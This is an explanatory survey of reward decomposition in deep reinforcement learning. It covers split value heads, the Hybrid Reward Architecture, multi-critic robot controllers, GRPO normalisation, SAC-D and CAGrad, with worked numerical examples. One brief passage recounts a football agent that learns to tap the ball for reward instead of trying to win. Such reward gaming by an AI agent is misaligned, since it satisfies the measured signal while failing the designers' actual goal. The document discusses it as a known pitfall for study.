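# Training failures when deep reinforcement learning splits its reward into several learned parts

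## How a reward is split, learned in parts and put back together

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it more numerical reward. Deep reinforcement learning does this with neural networks. Many agents earn rewards for several things at once. Developers usually add these rewards together and train the agent on the total. In reward decomposition, also called value decomposition, the agent instead learns a separate value, score or training signal for each reward, and the results are combined later.

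A walking robot might earn reward for the ground it covers, lose some for the energy its motors use, and lose a lot if it falls. Each of these signals is a reward component. Bipedal Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, has the same three components and a small extra one for keeping the head steady. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) used it to test an agent that splits its reward, in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Rewards for real robot controllers often have more components. In *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025) worked with several tasks that each had ten or more. They sort the components into task rewards, such as forward speed, and regularisers, such as penalties on motor torque, which keep the movement efficient and stable.

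### Values, targets and advantages

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. For the robot, it maps a state (joint angles, speeds, which foot is on the ground) to a movement, or to probabilities over movements. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later rewards shrunk by a discount γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it arrives one step later and 0.81 if it arrives two steps later. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the choice of γ with a short corridor that has a prize at one end. With γ = 0, the agent ignores everything beyond the next step. With γ = 1, a slow route to the prize earns the same return as a fast one, so the agent does not learn to prefer the fast one.

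The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. The state value V(s) is the expected return when the policy also picks the first action. Both depend on the policy. For example, a long stride by a walking robot has a higher Q-value if the policy steadies the robot afterwards than if it doesn't.

An agent could estimate these values by adding up the rewards it receives until the episode ends, but such totals are very noisy. Most of the methods discussed here instead use a bootstrapped target, r + γV(s′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted value that the network predicts for the next state. The temporal-difference error is this target minus the current prediction. Suppose the network predicts a value of 3 for the robot's current state, and the robot takes a stride that earns 3 and lands in a state with a predicted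 value of 1. With γ = 0.9, the target is 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9 and the error is 0.9, so training raises the prediction slightly. Q-learning applies the same method to Q-values, with the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which always uses the next action with the highest predicted value.

The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), or how much better the action is than what the policy gets on average from that state. Actor-critic methods use it to train an actor, which is the policy, alongside a critic, which estimates values. A positive advantage makes an action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that subtracting the critic's estimate leaves the expected policy update unchanged. A good estimate also makes individual updates less noisy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the actor-critic algorithm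 that recurs most in this field, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it as one of the most widely used in reinforcement learning. PPO clips each update to limit the benefit of changing the policy a lot at once.

### The sum of the parts

A conventional critic has one output. MacGlashan and colleagues instead give the network one output, called a head, for each reward component. They train each head with the algorithm's ordinary update, using only that component's reward, and add the heads together before improving the policy. The layers the heads share are called the shared trunk, and the weighted sum of the heads is called the composite value. More generally, the rule that combines the heads is called the aggregator, and turning several rewards or values into one number is called scalarisation.

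For a fixed policy this is bookkeeping. If the total reward is a weighted sum of components, R = w₁R₁ + … + wₘRₘ, then

Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + … + wₘQₘ(s, a).

The total Q-value is the weighted sum of the components' Q-values because expectation is linear. The return is a discounted sum of total rewards, and each total reward is a weighted sum of components, so the terms of the return can be grouped by component. The expectation of each group is that component's Q-value multiplied by its weight. The components can be non-linear functions of the state, as long as they are combined linearly. But every Qᵢ must be an average over the same futures, so all the heads must evaluate the same policy.

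Suppose the robot has two moves left. The first can be a long stride, which covers 3 units of ground and uses 2 of energy, or a short step, which covers 1 and uses 1. For the second move, its policy always walks on, which covers 1 more unit of ground and uses 1 more of energy. If the first move was a long stride, the robot has a one-in-five chance of falling on the second, which scores −1 on the falls component. The discount factor is 0.9.

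| Component | Weight | Q, long stride | Weighted | Q, short step | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward progress | 1 | 3.9 | 3.90 | 1.9 | 1.90 |
| Energy | 0.5 | −2.9 | −1.45 | −1.9 | −0.95 |
| Falls | 10 | −0.18 | −1.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.65 | | 0.95 |

A single critic trained on the total reward gives the same answer. The long stride earns 3 − 1 = 2 immediately and the second move earns 1 − 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 on average, so the long stride's value is 2 + 0.9 × (−1.5) = 0.65. The short step has a higher total value, although the forward head alone assigns a much higher value to the long stride.

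Advantages add up in the same way. If the policy opens with each move half the time, the state's value is 0.80 and the long stride's advantage is −0.15, which is the sum of +1.00 from progress, −0.25 from energy and −0.90 from the risk of falling.

The identity can fail when each head maximises its own value separately. Suppose the robot can choose, on its second move, between walking on and standing still, which uses no energy and earns no reward. After a long stride, the forward head's value is highest if the robot walks on (3.9), while the energy and falls heads' values are highest if it stands still (−2 and 0). The weighted sum of these values is 3.9 − 1 + 0 = 2.9. No behaviour earns that much, because the robot cannot walk on and stand still at the same time. The highest total it can achieve after the long stride is 2, by standing still.

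Separately greedy heads each predict returns as if the agent will later act only for that head's own reward. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) trained heads of this kind and pointed out that their sum generally differs from the true optimal Q-value. Separate training can also produce a non-optimal policy, and *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recounts an earlier counterexample in which Q-learning on each reward channel did so. Shared-policy heads avoid the problem because they all predict returns under the policy the agent follows. Training them with Q-learning requires only a small change. In *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023), every head builds its target from the same next action, the one with the highest summed value, which makes the result equivalent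 to training on the total reward.

### Four designs that share the name

The most direct design gives each known reward component its own value head. The components are already available because the designer wrote the reward as their sum. MacGlashan and colleagues only had to expose terms that eight standard simulated environments already computed internally, without changing the total reward. Each head predicts the long-run return from its component, and the agent combines these predictions into a composite value that it uses to choose actions.

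Sometimes only the total reward is available, as with a video game score, and the algorithm has to discover the components. Any total has endless valid splits, but most are useless. For example, two components that each carry half of every reward add up correctly but provide no new information. Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, therefore add two requirements: the agent should be able to obtain each component without obtaining the others, and no component should be trivial. Their training objective scores a split on both requirements, so that the parts come to resemble different resources the agent can collect. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) builds on the same idea. When components are discovered this way, training also determines what each one means, and that meaning is not guaranteed to match a category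 a person would recognise.

A reward model is a network that grades an agent's output, and some reward models return a separate grade for each of several attributes. *APE* (2026), a system that rewrites prompts for image generation and editing, can use a vision-language model to score an image on several test points and treat each score as its own reward. Such a model grades finished work rather than predicting future returns, so the question of whose future behaviour its output depends on hardly arises, but the grades still have to be combined.

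The last design computes a separate advantage for each reward and combines the advantages when the policy updates. In robotics the advantages usually come from value heads, so this design overlaps with the first. *Contact-Guided Exploration for Non-Prehensile Locomanipulation with Multi-Critic RL* (2026), which trains a robot to move objects without grasping them, sorts its rewards into three groups, gives each group a value head and a temporal-difference error, and feeds PPO a weighted sum of the three advantages. Language-model training often uses an algorithm that has no value heads.

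That algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which is now widely used to train reasoning models, according to *CorrGRPO* (2026). It keeps PPO's clipped update but drops the critic, which is typically as large as the language model, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes. For each prompt, the model generates a group of G responses, often about eight, and each response receives a reward. Group normalisation then subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, so the advantage of response j is Aⱼ = (rⱼ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G). Every token in the response receives this advantage. If four responses score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The model becomes "more like the answers marked as correct", as *Reinforcement Learning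 from Human Feedback* (2025) puts it. When there are several rewards, the common practice is to sum them and then normalise the total.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each reward before summing, which gives a different result from summing first and then normalising. The order matters because normalising divides by a standard deviation. Subtracting the mean alone would give the same result in either order.

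### What counts as instability

"Unstable" is a loose word in this literature, and papers use it for quite different troubles. Five symptoms matter here.

- The losses diverge. Bootstrapping carries this risk even without any splitting, because the network helps to set its own targets. Murphy describes a classic example with seven states in which every reward is zero and the correct values are all zero, yet the parameters grow without limit. It combines function approximation, bootstrapping and data from a policy other than the one under evaluation. In a split agent, MacGlashan and colleagues traced enormous critic losses on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, to rare early endings of an episode, whose effect on each component's value the heads predicted badly.
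- A score rises and then falls. When Liu and colleagues trained a language model on mathematics with GRPO and two rewards, the correctness score began to decline after about 400 steps.
- The agent never learns one component. On a task that required calls to external tools, the same researchers tried GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. Correctness improved as usual, while the reward for following the output format failed to converge.
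- One objective sinks while the total rises. If the robot's weighted progress goes from 40 to 60 and its weighted energy cost from 10 to 20, the total improves from 30 to 40 and a plot of the total shows nothing amiss. This symptom needs the most care. The extra energy may be exactly the price that the weights put on speed, and it is a training failure only if the robot could have had the speed for less.
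- Results vary widely between runs that differ only in their random seed. Across their eight environments, the best split agent of MacGlashan and colleagues slightly beat the unsplit one in aggregate, but with a broader spread of scores.

Variation between runs also limits what a comparison can show. Murphy warns that reinforcement learning experiments can have very high variance, and recommends averaging the middle half of many runs and reporting the uncertainty. Not everyone has the computing budget for that many runs. *Critic Architecture Matters* (2026) compared one combined critic with two separate ones on a humanoid robot, and the run with separate critics reached its targets 3.5 times faster. But there was only one run of each, and the runs also differed in the update rule, the curriculum and the reward weights, so the paper does not attribute the speedup to the separate critics.

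A policy can also be stable and wrong. On a harder version of Bipedal Walker with obstacles, a robot that moves at random falls far more often than it makes progress. MacGlashan and colleagues found that the penalty for falling dominated early decisions and could leave the agent standing still. Such an agent can have small losses and a steady score while stuck with a poor policy. The reward itself may also be at fault. Murphy describes a football-playing agent that earns reward for touching the ball and might learn to tap it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Smoother training would not fix either agent, and it might well make the second one better at tapping the ball.

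### Three views of splitting

Researchers disagree about whether splitting the reward is worthwhile. Van Seijen and colleagues argue that it helps because each component usually depends on only a few features of the world, so it is easier to learn than the total. Another view is that splitting makes learning harder, because the network must get many predictions right to produce behaviour that would otherwise need only one. MacGlashan and colleagues accept this difficulty in exchange for being able to inspect the agent's workings. A third view, found in multi-objective reinforcement learning and in the work of Munn and colleagues, is that summing the objectives early hides conflicts between them, so the objectives should stay separate until the policy update, or until someone has chosen among the possible trade-offs.

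## The case for splitting: each part is easier to learn

Van Seijen and colleagues argued for splitting because a component depends on fewer features of the world than the total does. They first tested this argument on a 10 × 10 grid with ten possible fruit locations. Each episode starts with fruit at five of these locations, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for each fruit it eats. The episode ends when all the fruit is gone or after 300 steps.

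The best achievable return depends on the agent's position and on which fruits are left, because the best route to one fruit depends on where the others are. With 100 positions and 638 possible sets of remaining fruit, there are 63,800 situations. If each fruit location has its own reward and its own head, a head that ignores the other fruits needs only the agent's position and whether its own fruit is still there, which makes 200 situations.

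Adding up ten such values does not give the optimal value for the whole task. Van Seijen and colleagues accept this because an agent uses its values only to rank actions. Two very different value functions can rank actions the same way, and one may be much easier to learn. Van Seijen and colleagues therefore replace the correct target with an easier one that still leads to a good policy, though usually not the best one. The benefit depends on the split, and they recommend one in which only a few state variables affect each part.

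### The Hybrid Reward Architecture

Their design, the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), has one head for each reward component, and the heads can share their lower layers. The aggregator is a plain sum, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. Training minimises

L(θ) = E[ Σₖ (yₖ − Qₖ(s, a; θ))² ], where yₖ = Rₖ + γ max Qₖ(s′, a′; θ′).

Here θ is the network's current parameters and θ′ is an earlier copy used to compute the targets. The maximum makes each head greedy with respect to its own value estimates.

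On the fruit task, the researchers compared HRA with a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network. Both agents used the same network, with 110 inputs, a hidden layer of 250 units, ten heads that each have one output for each of the four moves, and a fixed final layer that adds the heads together. The researchers trained DQN by comparing the sum with one target for the total reward, and HRA by comparing each head with its own target. If one head is too high by 2 and another is too low by 2, the errors cancel in the sum, so DQN corrects neither head while HRA corrects both.

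HRA clearly outperformed DQN, although the paper gives the results only as curves. The best version of HRA learned the values of a policy that moves at random, whereas the best DQN learned optimal values. HRA also beat a DQN trained on the random policy's values, which did worse than the ordinary DQN. The heads' values add up exactly when they all evaluate the same random policy, so these two agents had the same network and the same total to learn. This comparison is the cleanest evidence in the paper, though it comes from a small task whose reward splits unusually well.

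HRA improved further when each head received only the agent's position and the state of its own fruit. It improved by another large margin when the researchers also built in the fact that a head's value is zero once its fruit is gone. This made the problem small enough that they could remove the hidden layer, which turned each head into a lookup table with an exact entry for every square.

### Ms. Pac-Man

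HRA became well known for its result on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. The main baseline was A3C, an actor-critic algorithm, run both on raw pixels and on "channels", separate maps of where each kind of object is. The researchers scored the agents from the game's fixed start and from random points in a human player's game, where memorised moves are less useful.

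| Player | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier algorithms | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C with object channels | 2,423 | 589 |
| A3C with pixels | 2,168 | 626 |

HRA also needed less training, about 150 million frames compared with 800 million for A3C. A variant that memorised the moves it had used to clear each level reached 999,990 points, the most the game can display, but it relied on the fixed start.

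However, the researchers gave HRA the positions of the objects and what each was worth, so most of what it learned was the layout of four mazes. It built a table for each maze location it discovered, close to 1,800 in all, rather than training a deep network on the score. Each table held the value of reaching that location if Ms. Pac-Man moved at random. To value an object, the agent looked up the table for the object's current location and multiplied the result by a number the researchers had set by hand: 10 for a pellet, 50 for a power pellet, 200 for a fruit, 1,000 for an edible ghost and −1,000 for a dangerous one. After a scale mismatch made an early version's score fall in mid-training, they normalised the point-scoring heads and changed the number for dangerous ghosts to −10. The final agent also had two extra heads that encouraged exploration, and without any exploration it performed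 very poorly.

So the score does not isolate the effect of splitting. Van Seijen and colleagues reply that HRA can exploit such help much more than a single-head agent can. A3C gained little from the object channels, and its random-start score fell slightly. On the fruit task, DQN got worse with the structured network that had improved HRA.

The A3C result is good evidence against the idea that object positions alone explain the score. The DQN result is weaker evidence, because the structure of the network may be why DQN got worse. In the structured network, no head receives information about two fruits at once, so a sum of the heads cannot represent the best route through all of them. The structure therefore rules out the target that DQN normally learns, while it suits the one that HRA learns.

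A3C also had none of HRA's tables, multipliers or exploration heads. Splitting made the tables small enough to use, since each covers only about 1,000 states, while the object channels allow about 10⁷⁷ different inputs. This let designers who understood the game build in what they knew, but the comparison with A3C doesn't show whether several heads learn faster than one when neither agent has this help. Experiments on robots come closer to answering that question.

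### One head for each reward on a robot

The argument that each part depends on only a few variables is weaker when the heads share a policy. If an agent on the grid eats the nearest fruit first, the time it takes to reach the far corner depends on where the other fruits are, so the far corner's head needs that information too. On a walking robot, almost every reward depends on the whole body. *Reward-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives another reason to split, which is that a total reward doesn't show which part is responsible for a poor result. A robot's low total could come from an unnatural pose or an overloaded motor.

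They trained a simulated two-legged robot with ten joints and six rewards, for gait, forward steps, motor torque, pelvis height, orientation and falling. Their baseline was deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic algorithm for continuous movements. One variant replaced the critic's single output with six heads on a shared trunk, all of which evaluated the robot's actual policy. The heads had equal, fixed weights, and the other settings stayed the same. In principle, the actor in both versions is trained to increase the same total value, so any gain should come from a critic that learns better.

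The split version's reward began to rise after about 4,000 episodes, compared with 6,000 for the baseline. It also recovered from pushes more often. On slopes, though, the two did about equally well, and both cleared obstacles 1.2 cm high only about half the time. Huang and colleagues then ran both versions ten times on three standard simulated robots:

| Robot | One output | Several heads |
|---|---|---|
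| Hopper (one leg) | 3,477 ± 98 | 3,539 ± 24 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 2,399 ± 1,170 | 3,162 ± 1,264 |
| HalfCheetah | 12,423 ± 620 | 12,749 ± 502 |

The split version has the higher mean on all three tasks. On Hopper and HalfCheetah the gain is under 3 per cent. On Walker2d it is 32 per cent, but the standard deviations are so large that the difference over ten runs could be due to chance.

The full method also changes the heads' weights every 20 episodes, favouring components that earn high rewards or whose rewards vary a lot. With this addition, the two-legged robot's reward began to rise after 2,000 episodes, and the robot learned to balance before it learned to walk. On the standard robots, changing the weights improved the means by at most 2 per cent over fixed weights.

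In *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to choose how to weight the reward components. Their system, AHRS, uses PPO with one value branch for each reward. Before training, the language model writes a set of formulas that turn each component's average return and variance into a weight. Every 100 rounds of training, it selects one of these formulas based on the robot's performance on each component. It also writes one additional reward for the task.

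AHRS beat ordinary PPO by 6.48 per cent on average across six simulated tasks. The ablations help show where the gain came from. The table gives each version's change in total reward relative to PPO, calculated from the published means. All four versions split the critic.

| Task | One hand-written formula | Random choice of formula | Model's choice, no extra reward | Full AHRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
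| Four-legged robot on rough ground | +4.4% | +1.6% | +5.4% | +6.2% |
| Ant | −6.8% | −2.1% | +0.6% | +6.5% |
| Shadow robot hand | +5.0% | −2.6% | +6.4% | +9.2% |
| Quadcopter | +1.8% | +2.6% | +2.3% | +6.0% |
| Allegro robot hand | −2.1% | −10.7% | +1.8% | +3.2% |
| Cassie, a two-legged robot | +3.9% | +1.9% | +9.0% | +7.7% |

With the hand-written formula from the 2021 work, the split critic gained only about 1 per cent on average and did worse on two tasks. With randomly chosen formulas, it did worse on three. A split critic alone is therefore not enough for a reliable gain, and bad weights can more than cancel any benefit. The extra reward also explains part of the improvement, since it improved ordinary PPO by 2.34 per cent without any splitting. Huang and colleagues did not test a split critic with equal, fixed weights, so their results do not isolate the effect of splitting.

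### Separate critics for groups of rewards

More recent robot controllers often sort their rewards into two or three groups and train a separate critic for each. A common reason is that some rewards arrive at every step, such as those for matching a commanded speed, while others arrive only at certain moments, such as when a foot lands. *PUMA* (2026), a controller for four-legged robots that run obstacle courses, uses several critics to estimate value better when both kinds of reward are present. *APEX* (2025) instead separates rewards for imitating an expert's movements from rewards for the task, partly to reduce the time designers spend tuning the weights.

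Several groups have compared this design with a single critic on the same rewards, and some of the differences are large. *BeamDojo* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a humanoid robot to walk on stepping stones and narrow beams. One critic handled the ordinary walking rewards, and the other handled a penalty for placing part of a foot off the safe area. Over three training runs for each design, the robot crossed the hardest stepping stones in 91.67 per cent of attempts with two critics and 55.67 per cent with one. On balancing beams, it succeeded in 94.33 per cent of attempts with two critics and 70.33 per cent with one. On a course with gaps, which neither version had trained on, both succeeded 94.33 per cent of the time. The robot trained with one critic tended to correct its foot only when it was close to the next stone, while the robot trained with two adjusted it throughout the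 step.

In *TactileStep*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave a humanoid pressure-sensing insoles and rewarded it for landing softly. They compared two critics with one in simulation, keeping the reward terms and training budget the same. When the robot went down stairs, its average landing force was 321 newtons with two critics and 580 with one. The advantage was much smaller when it stepped down from a platform, where the force was 311 newtons with two critics and 334 with one. They don't report the spread across training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the variation between terrains is noise.

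The starkest result comes from a four-legged robot with an arm. In *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking*, Elanjimattathil Vijayan, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) trained it with three critics, one each for walking, arm movement and footstep timing. With one critic and the same rewards and weights, the robot never learned to walk. It stood still and moved its arm slightly more accurately than the three-critic robot.

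But the single-critic robot may simply have been optimising the trade-off set by its reward weights. Elanjimattathil Vijayan and colleagues normalise each critic's advantages before adding them, as did the team that trained the stepping-stone robot. Suppose the arm advantages typically vary by 5 and the walking advantages by 1. The arm would dominate a plain sum, but after separate normalisation both vary by 1 and affect the policy equally. The single-critic and multi-critic robots therefore have the same list of rewards but optimise different trade-offs between them.

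The same problem affects a second test on the robot with an arm. The researchers multiplied all the walking rewards or all the arm rewards by 5 and by 10. With one critic, the robot learned only the task with the larger rewards, while with three it learned both. But multiplying a group's rewards by 5 multiplies the standard deviation of its advantages by 5, which normalisation then cancels. A robot with separate normalisation should therefore learn both tasks whether or not its critics learn more easily.

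One experiment partly separates the two explanations. *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025) describes a four-legged robot that rides a skateboard, with separate critics for gliding, pushing and keeping its movements safe for real hardware. The researchers also trained two single-critic versions, one with the original reward weights and one with weights adjusted to match those used to combine the three critics' advantages. In tests on a real robot in six conditions, including carpet, a slope and uneven ground, the average success rate was 90 per cent with three critics, 70 per cent with one critic and adjusted weights, and 40 per cent with one critic and the original weights. Adjusting the weights alone closed more than half of the gap. The remaining 20 points could come from easier learning, but the paper is inconsistent about whether each condition had five or ten trials, both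 small numbers, and fixed weights cannot fully reproduce normalisation that adapts during training.

Evaluation can also exaggerate the benefit. In *Critic Architecture Matters*, the 3.5-fold speedup with separate critics came from a test that held every robot's fingers open, although the combined-critic robot had controlled its own fingers for most of its training. When it could control them in the test, the speedup fell to 1.3-fold. According to the paper, finding the cause of the remaining difference requires changing only the critic, keeping the curriculum, actions, rewards and update rule the same, and repeating the training with at least three random seeds. This experiment had been coded but not yet run.

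## The case against splitting: more predictions to learn for the same behaviour

An actor-critic agent needs only one number per action from its critic to improve its policy. If the critic is split into heads that all evaluate the same policy, perfect heads would add up to the number that a perfect single critic predicts, and real heads make errors. On this view, a split agent can at best match one with a single critic.

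This argument applies less to the Hybrid Reward Architecture, whose heads have an easier target, than to the shared-policy heads of MacGlashan and colleagues. Those researchers wanted component values so that they could diagnose problems and measure each component's influence on decisions, and they hoped that splitting the reward would not make the policy worse.

### Splitting soft actor-critic

They started from soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from a replay buffer, a store of the agent's past steps. SAC adds a reward bonus for entropy, or variety in the choice of actions, so that the policy doesn't settle too early. It also trains two critics and builds each target from the lower of their predictions, to counter inflated values. A policy trained to maximize predicted values tends to pick actions that a critic has overestimated, and those overestimates then feed into later targets.

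The split version, SAC-D, gives each critic one head per reward component and one more for the entropy bonus. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft-landing task with nine reward components, each critic goes from one output to ten. MacGlashan and colleagues kept the published settings for SAC, including two hidden layers of 256 units, and did not tune them for SAC-D. This is a fair test of whether splitting works without retuning, but it may understate what a tuned split agent could do.

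MacGlashan and colleagues ran every version ten times on each of eight simulated control tasks. The simplest version, SAC-D-Naive, applies SAC's update to each head separately. It did significantly worse than SAC across the eight tasks, although both agents had the same total reward to maximise. The researchers needed two repairs to match SAC.

### Taking every target from one critic

The first repair concerns the rule of using the lower prediction. Suppose the two critics make these predictions for the next state and action:

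| | Critic A | Critic B | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward progress | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Energy | −4 | −3 | −4 |
| Total | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Ordinary SAC would use the lower total, 5. SAC-D-Naive takes the lower value for each component, 8 from critic B and −4 from critic A, for a total of 4, which is lower than either critic's total. With positive weights, adding the lower component values can never give more than the lower total, so the naive rule can only make the estimate more pessimistic, and bootstrapping carries that pessimism into later targets.

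The problem gets worse with more heads. Suppose all the heads' errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The lower of two predictions is then about 0.56σ too low on average, so with nine heads the naive total, which adds up the lower prediction for each head, is about 5.1σ too low. Adding up the heads first and then choosing the lower total gives a result only about 1.7σ too low, because the error in a sum of nine heads has a standard deviation of 3σ.

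SAC-D instead compares the two composite values and takes every component's target from the critic with the lower one. In the example, it uses 8 and −3 from critic B, which add up to 5, as in SAC. SAC-D performed about as well as SAC or slightly worse on most tasks, and much worse on Ant. Some of the naive version's poor performance therefore came from an easily fixed mistake in converting SAC, rather than from the number of predictions.

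### Balancing the heads' gradients

The other repair deals with the shared trunk. A gradient describes how a loss changes as each of the network's parameters changes. Each head has its own loss and therefore its own gradient for the trunk's parameters, and ordinary training follows the average of these gradients. If the gradients conflict, a step that makes one head more accurate makes another less accurate. If one gradient is much larger than the rest, it can dominate the average.

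Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, introduced a method called CAGrad for networks that learn several tasks at once. It looks for a step close to the average gradient that does the most for whichever task gains least. If gᵢ is the gradient of loss i, g₀ is the average gradient and d is the step direction, CAGrad solves

max over d of minᵢ ⟨gᵢ, d⟩, subject to ‖d − g₀‖ ≤ c‖g₀‖.

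Each update changes the network's parameters by −αd, where α is a small learning rate, and ⟨gᵢ, d⟩ is approximately how fast loss i falls. The constant c sets how far the step can differ from the average.

For example, take a trunk with two parameters and two heads whose gradients are (6, 0) and (−2, 2). Following their average, (2, 1), reduces the first head's loss at a rate of 12 but increases the second head's loss at a rate of 2. With c = 0.5, CAGrad gives approximately (1.21, 1.79) instead, which reduces the first loss at a rate of 7.3 and the second at a rate of 1.2.

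A real network has far too many parameters to search for d directly. CAGrad therefore solves an equivalent problem with only one unknown weight per task. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and they form a mixture of the gradients, g_w = Σwᵢgᵢ. CAGrad chooses the weights that minimise ⟨g_w, g₀⟩ + c‖g₀‖‖g_w‖, then takes the step

d = g₀ + c‖g₀‖ g_w / ‖g_w‖.

At c = 0, the method is ordinary gradient descent. Liu and colleagues proved that for any c below 1 it converges to a stationary point of the average loss, provided the losses are smooth and the learning rate is small enough. The proof assumes fixed losses, but a critic's targets change throughout training.

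MacGlashan and colleagues treated each head's squared error as a task, set c to 0.5, and used Adam, a common optimiser that smooths gradients over time and rescales each parameter's step. *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* (2026) shows how both operations can bring back a conflict that an earlier calculation had removed. If Adam shrank the second parameter's step by a factor of four in the example above, the direction would become (1.21, 0.45) and the second head's loss would rise again. The paper discusses ConFIG rather than CAGrad, but SAC-D also passes CAGrad's output through Adam.

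### Rare endings on Ant

The large critic losses on Ant came from episodes that ended early. Even an untrained policy rarely ends an episode of Ant by failing, so the replay buffer contains few examples of early endings. When an episode does end this way, the robot receives no further rewards for moving or staying healthy and no further penalties for its movements. The correct future value of every component drops to zero at the same time, and heads trained on few endings predict it with large errors. The resulting gradients destabilised SAC-D.

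SAC faces the same endings with a single output. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that it may suffer less because positive and negative components partly cancel in the total. Suppose the critic overlooks an ending and predicts these future values:

| Component | Prediction | Correct value | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward progress | 50 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Movement cost | −80 | 0 | 6,400 |
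| Bonus for staying healthy | 50 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Total | 20 | 0 | 400 |

The single critic has a squared error of 400, compared with an average of 3,800 across the three heads. This kind of cancellation was a drawback for DQN on the fruit task, but it does no harm when an agent needs only the total, and it protects the network from large updates.

The protection depends on the signs, however. If the predicted movement cost were −10, splitting would make the error smaller. The total would be 90 and its squared error 8,100, while the three heads' squared errors would average 1,700.

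To check whether early endings were the cause, MacGlashan and colleagues trained both agents on a version of Ant that never ends early. Both did better, the gap between them shrank considerably, and SAC-D's critic loss became much smaller. This is good evidence that early endings caused the problem, but weaker evidence for cancellation, because removing the endings removes the large errors whether or not they would have cancelled in the total. A direct test would compare the error in the total with the errors in the components on the same endings.

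CAGrad also repaired most of the damage on the ordinary version of Ant. It tended to give the least weight to the heads with the largest losses, which kept a few huge errors from dominating the trunk's training. MacGlashan and colleagues think that handling endings and training data more carefully might make CAGrad unnecessary.

### What the repairs cost and what they gained

With both repairs, SAC-D matched SAC on most tasks and clearly beat it on the version of Bipedal Walker with obstacles. This is the main reply to the case against splitting, because if extra predictions could only hinder learning, the split agent should not have won anywhere. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that learning the components may sometimes help in the same way as auxiliary tasks, which are extra predictions that help a network learn useful features.

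The win might also have come from the training setup. The experiments collected experience on one machine and trained the networks on another without synchronizing them, so a slower learner could receive more new experience between updates. When the researchers repeated the comparison with exactly one update per step of experience, SAC-D with CAGrad was still ahead after a million updates, averaged over ten runs. However, they make no strong claim about when a split agent will do better.

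The win also took a lot of computing time. The table gives average training speeds on this task and the time a million updates would take at each.

| Agent | Updates per second | Time for a million updates |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 174 | 1.6 hours |
| SAC-D | 142 | 2.0 hours |
| SAC-D with CAGrad | 26 | 10.7 hours |

The extra heads alone reduce training speed by 18 per cent. CAGrad makes training almost seven times slower than SAC, because it solves a small optimisation problem at every update. MacGlashan and colleagues used a general-purpose solver, and a faster one might reduce the slowdown. With the solver they used, a designer who only wanted a good policy could have trained SAC six times in the same period and kept the best result. SAC-D without CAGrad avoids most of the slowdown, but it did not beat SAC on the obstacle course.

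### Does CAGrad beat a plain sum of losses?

Whether splitting is worthwhile therefore depends partly on whether CAGrad is necessary. The evidence on this comes mostly from multi-task learning, where one network learns several separate tasks. Such networks are usually trained by adding up the tasks' losses and following the gradient of the sum. SAC-D without CAGrad is almost the same, since it averages the losses of its heads. Adding losses differs from adding rewards because a network trained on summed losses still has to learn every prediction.

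Liu and colleagues reported that CAGrad outperformed this method on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. With SAC as the learning algorithm, CAGrad raised the average success rate from 49 to 83 per cent on ten tasks and from 36 to 52 per cent on fifty.

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, argued that such comparisons had underestimated the plain sum. In their Meta-World experiments, they trained it with standard techniques from single-task learning: a larger replay buffer, a penalty on large weights in the actor, and normalising rewards when the agent draws them from the buffer. None of the specialised methods they tested then did significantly better on ten or fifty tasks. These included PCGrad, which removes the conflicting part of each task's gradient and had beaten the plain sum in earlier work.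 On fifty tasks, a run with the plain sum took about 15 hours, while PCGrad and two other methods took more than a week.

They found the same pattern in three image-recognition problems, one of which had 40 tasks. They suggest, as a partial explanation, that the specialised methods act as regularisers, which reduce overfitting. Several of these methods can stop at points where the summed loss could still fall, much like ending training early. They suspect that PCGrad did slightly better on fifty Meta-World tasks because it evens out differences in the size of the tasks' returns, which a method that needs less computation could also do.

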